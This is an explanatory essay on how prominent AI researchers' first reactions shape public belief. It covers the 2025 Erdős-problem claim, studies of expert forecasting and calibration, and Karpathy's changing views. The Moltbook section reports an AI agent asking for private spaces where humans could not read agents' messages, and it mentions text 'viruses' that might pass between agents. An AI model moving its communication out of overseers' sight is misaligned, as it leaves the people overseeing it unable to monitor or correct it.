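# How a few prominent researchers' public reactions shape what people believe about AI developments

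## What happens when a prominent researcher reacts in public

Much of what the public believes about artificial intelligence comes from a small number of well-known researchers and executives. When a company announces a new model or result, these people often say within hours what they think it means, usually on the social network X. Journalists quote them, and other researchers, investors and officials read them. A *first reaction* is a public statement about what an AI event means, made within hours or days, before independent checks have finished. First reactions may be enthusiastic, sceptical or alarmed. An episode from October 2025 drew both enthusiastic and sceptical ones, and enough time has passed to see how they held up.

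### The Erdős claim of October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left a great many unsolved problems scattered across some 1,500 papers and many letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, Erdős Problems, which gives each problem a page and a status, roughly "open" or "solved".

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and noticed Problem 339, which looked too easy to still be open. Sawhney gave it to ChatGPT, which returned a reference to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the story on X. Bubeck worded the post carefully, putting "solved" in quotation marks and saying that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had done it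 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago".

Sawhney had meanwhile contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently taken leave from academia to work at OpenAI, and the two ran the same kind of search on the rest of the list. Within the week, Sellke reported on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then shared the news in stronger words, quoted in eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025): "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil added that all of them had been open for decades.

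So the claim had changed from "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", and other OpenAI researchers repeated it. According to The Decoder, one of them, Bubeck, used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

Bloom replied almost at once that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers that he personally had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's post, as Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* reports. Colleagues, including Bubeck, deleted most of their own posts and apologised. The affair was over by the early morning of Monday 20 October, when Nusca (2025) summarised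 it for Fortune in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*.

The dispute arose from the word "open", which on Bloom's site means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In the site's FAQ, Bloom tells visitors not to assume that a problem labelled "unsolved" is in fact unsolved. Sawhney and Sellke gave a working definition a month later, in their part of Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*: the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on Problem 490 before finding that someone had already solved it in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

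GPT-5's work was still rather good. Sawhney and Sellke gave it a link to, or a screenshot of, each problem labelled open and told it to look for a solution anyway. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that is full of other problems and is cited by about 700 later works. The solution to Problem 1043 was in a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which the model translated. The paper that settles Problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and uses different terms from his, so an ordinary keyword search would very likely have missed it. Bloom himself called this ability "useful and impressive enough" without the embellishment.

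The same project also produced one piece of new mathematics. Problem 848 was still unsolved, and GPT-5 suggested the key idea for solving it. The model then made many errors in trying to carry the idea through, and Sawhney completed the proof, drawing also on comments that three users had left on Bloom's site. Weil had announced ten new solutions, but a month later the actual count was one.

### What the mockery missed

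In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column of 22 October, Olson (2025) treated the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", and wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. In *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, Landymore compared what the model did to copying someone else's homework. Both descriptions are unfair to the software, because GPT-5 had cited the papers that contained the solutions, and the claim of novelty came from Weil.

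The forecast proved less accurate than the description. In January 2026 two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, to solve Problem 728. Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, described it as solved "more or less autonomously by AI". On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

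In August 2026 Bloom picked out the 68 open conjectures left on the site that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting. By 29 October mathematicians and AI systems had settled 17 of them, many through a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Across the whole site, 420 of 1,105 problems were no longer open at the end of October 2025. A year later the figure was 576 of 1,221, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026). Humans solved some of these, and others had old solutions that someone found.

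This does not vindicate Weil, whose post was false when he wrote it. The same mistake also recurred as the models improved. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that an AI had solved Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had resolved it himself. Barreto admitted that this had happened to him twice. The October episode suggested that some OpenAI staff read their colleagues' posts carelessly, but it was poor evidence of what AI would be able to do in mathematics. Hassabis and LeCun were right about the announcement, which was all they were commenting on, and readers who took their scorn as a forecast were mistaken. The episode still hurt reputations, and when the unit distance proof appeared, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cited Weil's deleted post as a reason for scrutiny.

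### From judgment to correction

Most first reactions go through the same stages as this one. Someone forms a judgment, as Weil did when he read Sellke's post, and shares it publicly. A vice president's account reaches more people than a mathematician's. Others copy the judgment, as Weil's colleagues did, and then the press and the public repeat it before someone finally checks it. The wording tends to change as it spreads. The Decoder even changed "misrepresentation" in Bloom's correction to the milder "misinterpretation".

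The check came unusually fast in October because one identifiable person had assigned the disputed label and could explain what it meant. The pessimistic reading of the episode went through the same early stages, but the evidence against it took months to arrive. That evidence was a proof about distances, which came in May, and few readers would have connected it with a joke they had enjoyed the previous autumn.

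An *insider* is someone who works, or recently worked, at an organisation developing leading AI models and who may know things the public does not. Weil, Sellke and Bubeck were insiders, and so were Hassabis and LeCun at rival firms. *Private information* is evidence that one person has and others cannot see directly. Sellke had some because he had run the searches and read the results. Weil said he had misread Sellke's post, which anyone on X could have read. But readers had no way of knowing that, because a statement about OpenAI's model from an OpenAI vice president looks just like a report from someone who has seen the proofs.

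*Deference* means adopting another person's judgment because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons for it. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe from the evidence alone, before considering what others think. Suppose a mathematician who uses Bloom's site sees Weil's post. She knows the limits of the "open" label and has watched GPT-5 get proofs wrong, so she might give the claim a 5% chance of being true. Then she considers that a senior person at OpenAI probably knows more than she does, and moves to 50%. (The numbers are invented.) There is nothing wrong with that, but if she tells her friends "about even odds" without mentioning the 5%, they will take it as a mathematician's own assessment when it is mostly based on Weil's. In the extreme case, an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

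### Why deference is often reasonable

Most questions about AI are too hard for people to judge for themselves, as an example from mathematics shows. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes how, in December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI system on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. The system's own checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Five mathematicians split four to one over whether a step in one proof needed more justification, and they still disagreed after further debate.

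Readers lack either the training or the time to repeat that work. Price, who has gotten several solutions from chatbots, admits to lacking the mathematics to verify them and relies on people who have it. Deferring in this way is clearly right, because someone who never deferred would have no opinion on most results in AI, or would base one on their own recent experience with a free chatbot.

Insiders also see systems that nobody else can use. In August 2025 Bubeck tested GPT-5 Pro on a theorem about gradient descent, a standard method that looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The theorem concerns how large the steps can be while ensuring that each one lowers the function by no more than the step before. The first version of a recent paper had proved this for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function's slope can change. Given that version,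 GPT-5 Pro extended the result to 1.5/L. The true limit is 1.75/L. At the end of the write-up, Bubeck mentions that OpenAI's internal models, which could think for hours, had derived the 1.75/L bound without seeing the paper.

A person who knew this in the autumn of 2025 had grounds for optimism that the public lacked. Someone who trusted the general enthusiasm of OpenAI's staff that October would therefore have had a better picture of the next twelve months than someone who trusted the columnists, even though the staff's specific claim was wrong. This is a single case, though, and hindsight makes the choice look easy, since insiders can also be enthusiastic about things that never arrive.

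### Why AI makes deference harder

The first difficulty is that checking a result takes longer than posting about it. Weil's post took a minute to write, whereas Feng and colleagues held back their results to investigate them. At one point they believed they had nine new solutions, which a team in a hurry would have announced. Literature searches and outside experts ruled out five, some of them only after the paper was public, leaving four. The mathematics in the discarded cases was generally fine, but other people had found the solutions earlier.

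Secrecy causes a different problem. Insiders' private information is a reason to defer to them, but without it other people can't tell whether they deserve that deference. The most impressive mathematical results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) complains. Failures are especially easy to leave out. Feng and colleagues observe that people who argue that AI is "accelerating science" tend to present the successes and omit the hours that experts spent checking wrong answers. Disclosure has improved somewhat. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release had 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems, so readers can at least calculate a rough success rate, although only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced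 them.

Commercial interests also affect who speaks and how loudly. Weil's employer sells GPT-5. Hassabis and LeCun, who led the jeering, worked for two of its competitors. Bloom, a university mathematician, had no product to sell. A commercial interest doesn't make a statement false, and Hassabis's was fair, but people who have seen only a seller's excitement and a rival's contempt have not yet heard from anyone disinterested.

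Finally, few claims about AI come with an agreed test. Mathematics is close to the best case, since a computer can check a suitably written proof line by line. But a proof checker would not have helped in October, when the dispute was over whether the ten solutions were new. They were already in the literature. Claims that a model truly reasons, or that human-level AI is two years away, are much harder to verify than the status of Problem 339, and no one can settle them the way Thomas Bloom settled the October dispute.

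Many of the people who believed Weil that weekend were behaving sensibly, given what they could see. But if everyone had believed him, the error would have gone uncorrected. It was corrected because Bloom had his own knowledge of the subject and used it to contradict a far more powerful company. Deference can therefore be reasonable for each person and still leave the group worse informed, if it keeps the few who know better from speaking up.

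## How accurate prominent experts are

Deferring to an expert makes people's beliefs more accurate only if the expert is right more often than they are. Psychologists have tested this on political and economic experts since the 1980s, and a smaller set of forecasts about AI has now been scored. The experts in these studies mostly know more than novices, but they are much too confident, and the famous ones seem to be more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

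### How to score a forecast

Anyone can score a forecast that comes with a number and a deadline. *Calibration* is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a person is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred claims they hold at 80% confidence should prove true. *Overprecision* means being surer of a judgment than its accuracy warrants. Overprecise forecasts give probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, or ranges that are too narrow, such as "two to three years" for something that could easily take ten.

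Good calibration isn't enough on its own. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Researchers therefore prefer a measure that also rewards telling wet days from dry ones, and a common choice is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the difference. The score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. (The original version adds up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. A US intelligence forecasting tournament used that version from 2011 to 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment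 Project*.)

Suppose an expert makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and seven come true. Each of the seven adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three misses adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2.50 and the average is 0.25, the same score a person who knew nothing would get by saying 50% every time. Had the expert said 70% each time, the average would have been a better 0.21, so overconfidence erased the whole benefit of the expert's knowledge. In general, when someone says *p* and such claims come true with frequency *f*, the average score is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The first term, here 0.04, is the penalty for poor calibration. The second, here 0.21, is the uncertainty that remains even when the stated probability matches the frequency.

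When political experts in a twenty-year study were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. This is how the psychologist Philip Tetlock sums up the study's main finding in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

### Tetlock's political experts

In the mid-1980s, Tetlock began collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He published the results in 2005. The participants typically had a doctorate and about twelve years of experience, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and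 Tetlock, 2011) puts the number of predictions at about 28,000, while the Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361. The larger figure is about three times the smaller, presumably because it counts each outcome separately.

The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but lost narrowly to a mechanical rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all of these. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, and experts were no better inside their own field than outside it.

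Better forecasters differed from worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things by one big idea and often use words like "certain" and "impossible". "Foxes" draw on many sources, qualify what they say and change their minds more readily. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required and hedgehogs only 19%. Foxes narrowly beat random guessing and sometimes the more-of-the-same rule, while hedgehogs did worse than random guessing.

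Unfortunately, hedgehogs make better television guests. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of the book, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts "in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked far from the limelight. This correlation could arise because fame makes people overconfident or because producers book people who already are, but the cause matters less than the pattern to a reader deciding whom to believe.

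Optimists and pessimists were both overconfident. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock describes "boomsters", who gave their rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance on average and saw 15% of them come true, and "doomsters", who gave bleak scenarios 70% and saw 12% come true. If every forecast had been exactly at those averages, the Brier scores would be about 0.38 for the boomsters and 0.44 for the doomsters. Both groups would have done far better by always saying 50%, which scores 0.25 (lower is better).

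People often exaggerate these results. The Journal of Accountancy told its readers that the experts did no better than monkeys throwing darts, and nearly two decades later Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues were still correcting that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that the study asked about controversial questions and left out the core findings on which experts agree. Caplan is right, and Tetlock's results are no reason to ignore economists on the effects of rent control. But his objection gives little reason to trust experts' first reactions to AI developments, because these are nearly always about questions on which experts disagree.

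### What expertise improves

An expert could be overconfident and still worth hearing if their guesses are good. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, distinguished overconfidence from accuracy. They put the same 40 questions to 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group acted as experts on one half and novices on the other. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value. They were told to expect the true value to fall outside about four of the 40 ranges.

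On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges contained the true answer 44% of the time and the student novices' ranges 41%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. On questions that asked for quantities, the experts did a little better, 43% to 36%, mainly because the students gave ranges that were much too narrow for an industry whose figures run into the billions.

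So expertise reduced the error and narrowed the stated range, but left overprecision about the same. A narrow range can still be useful. A buyer learns more from an estimate that a house will sell for $480,000 to $520,000 than from one of $200,000 to $800,000, even if the narrow range misses more often. But listeners trust experts' ranges too much. When McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions, the students expected the novices' ranges to contain the truth 48% of the time, which was close to the actual rate, and the experts' ranges to contain it 75% of the time, which was far too high.

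Some of these "experts" were undergraduates answering trivia about their own campus, so the exact figures don't carry over to AI researchers. Still, McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management gave ranges they were 90% or 95% confident in, and those ranges contained the right answer only 40–60% of the time. If a leading researcher says some capability is two to four years away, three years is probably a better central guess than a layperson would make, but the range should probably be much wider than two to four.

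### Why one spectacular hit proves little

Many prominent forecasters owe their reputation to one prediction that everyone else got wrong. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation collected by the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme events, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others.

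Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, one of the few forecasters to predict high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited his prediction to a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A made-up example shows why this happens. Five of a hundred quarters contain an economic shock. A careful forecaster predicts a shock twice and is right once. A reckless forecaster predicts one 40 times and is right three times. The reckless forecaster's extra hits bring more fame, but that forecaster is wrong in 39 quarters (37 false alarms and two missed shocks), while the careful one is wrong in five (one false alarm and four missed shocks).

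Suppose that one forecaster in ten is reckless. Of a hundred forecasters, six of the ten reckless ones predict a given shock, and so do 18 of the 90 careful ones. A quarter of those who got it right are therefore reckless, compared with a tenth of all forecasters. If the calls are independent, reckless forecasters make up half of those who predicted two shocks in a row and three-quarters of those who predicted three. So the longer a forecaster's run of correct calls, the worse the forecaster probably is. This assumes that reckless forecasters get their hits by predicting shocks often. If some people could foresee shocks without raising false alarms, a run of hits would be a good way to find them.

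*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same thing with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a part that is pure chance. A "perfect" forecaster predicts exactly the knowable part, while an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. But among only the largest 5% or so of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's error is 1.35 and the extremist's is 1.16. Chance usually added a lot to these outcomes, which an honest forecast can't include but the extremist's bias happens to match.

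Newspapers tend to judge forecasters this way, by looking back after a crash and asking who predicted it. The remedy is to calculate what share of the shocks a person predicted actually happened. In the example, that share is one in two for the careful forecaster and three in forty for the reckless one.

### Scored forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 80 "superforecasters" (generalists with proven records) and 89 experts in the relevant fields. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's performance on tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects; QuALITY, which tests the reading of long passages; and a gold-medal performance at the International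 Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
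| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95, both very poor. One question can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, since events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying, but they aren't really independent, because a single mistake about the pace of progress would produce all of them.

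The experts may have understood AI better, but some of their advantage may also come from a general habit of expecting technology to advance quickly, which AI did. On climate technology, the experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters, and there it made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32, but the actual amount was 0.01.

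Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but, as in Tetlock's study, individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many questions favored these rules because they concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

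The tournament also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about various long-term catastrophic risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Neither researchers who are alarmed about extinction nor those who find the alarm silly can therefore claim support from the better forecasters. Questions that resolve in 2030 will provide a further test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Institute has also planned a panel that follows expert predictions of AI progress over time, which could show whether the experts learn from their errors.

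### Famous misses

Individual researchers have made confident public predictions that proved wrong, both overestimating and underestimating AI progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later radiologists were still reading scans, and Hinton has since conceded that his remark was too broad.

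The sceptics' errors showed sooner. In January 2022 LeCun said on a podcast that a language model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year chatbots were explaining this without difficulty. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and over the next three years language models improved on MATH and MMLU by more than most forecasters had thought likely. Marcus can reply that he meant a wall in reliability and understanding, which test scores don't measure. The essay's title included no number or date that could settle the dispute.

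People remember these predictions because they failed, so they aren't a fair sample for estimating how often Hinton, LeCun or Marcus is wrong. Judging anyone's accuracy from only their worst misses or only their best hits gives a biased result.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a cleaner case because forecasters had predicted when it would be resolved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. In July the forecast on the site Metaculus was the 2040s, and just before the announcement it was still about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026, because many users don't update their forecasts.

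The forecast was less wrong than it sounds, because predicting 2035 allows for an earlier proof. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the standard formula for cumulative risk: if the chance is *f* in each period, the chance of at least one occurrence in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. If forecasters gave even odds of a proof by 2035, and thought it equally likely in each of the nine years (given that none had come earlier), then *f* is about 7% a year. A proof in the first year would have a one-in-fourteen chance, making it roughly as surprising as the Olympiad gold was to the experts of 2022. The stronger criticism is that forecasters had already seen AI outrun expectations on several mathematical tests and underestimated it again.

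Denrell and Fang's argument works best where surprises are rare and due to chance. It applies less well to AI between 2022 and 2026, when outcomes that most forecasters thought unlikely kept happening. People who had consistently predicted fast progress therefore deserve some credit, but less than a count of their correct predictions suggests, because "AI will beat expectations" is one prediction that can come true many times.

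Forecasters can overcorrect too. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, a prediction market's odds that P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Traders put the chance of a verified answer within 37 days at 16%. Mowshowitz thought that was too high, but he thought the prices for 2029 and later were too low.

### Whether insiders do better

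One could argue that most of this evidence doesn't apply to AI researchers. Tetlock's experts were predicting elections and wars from much the same news as everyone else, whereas someone at an AI company may have already seen an unreleased model demonstrate the capability being debated.

The Riemann case partly supports the defence. Alpöge's timeline ends with a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November, four days before the announcement. During those four days, anyone who had seen the proof knew more about the question than all the forecasters on Metaculus. Claude itself, when asked whether such an effort would succeed within a 40-day window, put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. According to Mowshowitz, its biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because it had already happened. Outsiders can make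 the same mistake when an insider hints at a result.

But knowing about an existing proof is different from forecasting one. Secret information helps forecasters less than they think when the outcome depends on what many other people will do. Gardner and Tetlock report that access to classified information did not distinguish the better political experts from the worse.

Expertise does help with some forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compared specialists with generalists on forecasts running up to 25 years ahead. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. The samples were small, and the researchers acknowledge many flaws in the study. Still, the difference is plausible, because a country needs reactors or centrifuges before it can build a bomb and specialists know what to look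 for, whereas borders can move for many reasons. Predicting what AI models will be able to do next year is probably more like predicting nuclear proliferation, since computing power, training methods and early results give some warning. Insiders also help decide what their companies build and when to release it, an advantage Tetlock's experts lacked. Expertise seems less likely to help in predicting AI's effect on employment in ten years, which is more like predicting border changes.

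It therefore helps to separate three skills that prominent researchers often seem to have together: building AI systems, assessing present results and predicting consequences. Most of them became prominent by building AI systems. Assessing a result means judging whether a proof is correct and new, or whether a model did what its makers claim, and an outsider is sometimes better placed to do that, as Bloom was in October 2025. Predicting consequences means saying what a result will do to science, jobs or human safety. Hinton knew how neural networks learn to read images, but his remark about radiologists went wrong when he moved from that knowledge to advice about how many doctors to train, which required a different skill.

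Feedback is a large part of the difference. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, and Gardner and Tetlock list weather forecasters, who learn every day whether it rained, among the best calibrated professionals. Researchers who train models get that kind of feedback on whether a method works, but a researcher who predicts the end of radiology must wait five or ten years for an answer, and has usually moved on to other predictions by then.

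## What shapes a first reaction

A first reaction depends on the author's judgment, but also on what they saw first, how well they can gauge a tool's effect on their own work, and why they chose to post when others stayed silent. Andrej Karpathy is a useful example because his public assessments of AI swung down and then up between October 2025 and February 2026. He was a founding member of OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla, and nearly two million people follow him on X, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*.

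### Moltbook

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site whose members were supposed to be AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on someone's computer. People set up an agent, often with the open-source software OpenClaw, gave it a few personality traits and sent it to the site to post, comment and vote. Officially, humans could only watch. Posts soon covered automating Android phones, complaints about owners, and a religion called Crustafarianism. One agent asked for private spaces where humans couldn't read what agents wrote to each other.

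Karpathy wrote on X that what was happening on a new social network for AI agents was "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". ("Takeoff" means a period in which AI rapidly improves beyond human control.) Elon Musk went further on Saturday 31 January, reacting to one of Karpathy's posts with "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control. The investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot of a post titled "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" and called it "terrifying", according to Landymore's *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans*.

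On Monday 2 February the cloud security company Wiz published a review of Moltbook. Gal Nagli, who led the work, had obtained credentials that would let anyone pose as any agent, and he could also edit any existing post. He easily reached a database of owners' email addresses and agents' private messages, then helped Moltbook fix the flaws. By Thursday the site listed more than 1.6 million agents, but Wiz had found only about 17,000 human owners, or nearly a hundred agents each, according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). Nagli said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts, which would be most of the total if the site still counted them. Some of the most popular screenshots were fake. Nobody could tell a person's post from an agent's, so the share of posts written by humans is unknown.

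By then, Karpathy had published a long follow-up in response to people who accused him of overhyping the site. He agreed that it was a "dumpster fire", full of spam, scams and posts that people had prompted or faked to earn advertising money. He advised readers not to run the software, and said he had been scared even when running his own agent in an isolated environment. He also acknowledged that people had made language models talk to each other before.

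But he thought the experiment mattered. It was the first time anyone had connected about 150,000 fairly capable agents, each with its own data and tools, through one shared forum, and he expected the effects to be hard to predict. They might include "viruses" made of text that pass from agent to agent. He doubted that a coordinated "Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, was forming. He argued that his critics were looking at the current state of the technology rather than its direction, which was his concern. He conceded that he might be overhyping what was on the site that day, but was sure he wasn't overhyping large networks of autonomous agents in principle.

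Karpathy posted the follow-up late on Friday 30 January, before Musk's post about the singularity and more than two days before Wiz published its findings. Those findings therefore didn't prompt his concession. He already knew about most of the problems within hours of his first post, which had mentioned none of them. Press accounts nonetheless made the follow-up look like a retreat. Huamani wrote that Karpathy "later backtracked", and Landymore put the concession after "reality set in".

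### From "slop" to "basically work"

Three months earlier, in the same week as the Erdős affair, Karpathy had made news for the opposite reason. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies don't use agents in place of employees because "they just don't work". He said the industry was pretending that the technology was amazing, "and it's not. It's slop." He expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve. In the transcript, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he also says "The models are amazing" a few sentences after "slop", and calls current agents extremely impressive tools that he uses daily.

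Andrej Karpathy had just spent a month writing nanochat, an 8,000-line program that covers every step of building a small chatbot. He had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors, and the coding agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also bloated the code and used outdated functions, and he judged them "not net useful" for that work. They did help with routine code and with a part written in Rust, a language he didn't know well.

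Many people heard only the criticism in Karpathy's interview. The chief executive of a prediction-market company wrote, "If this Karpathy interview doesn't pop the AI bubble, nothing will" (quoted in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, Roytburg, 2025). Others concluded that Gary Marcus had been right all along, according to *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline* (Miessler, 2025). Karpathy replied that ten years should count as a very bullish timeline for artificial general intelligence. He had called his view pessimistic only relative to the industry's forecasts.

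In November Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. His example was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

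| Date | Employer | What Karpathy said |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Eureka Labs, his own education company | Agents "just don't work" as employees and need about a decade |
| January 2026 | Eureka Labs | Agents now do 80% of his coding; Moltbook is "incredible" and also a "dumpster fire" |
| February 2026 | Eureka Labs | Coding agents "basically work" since December |
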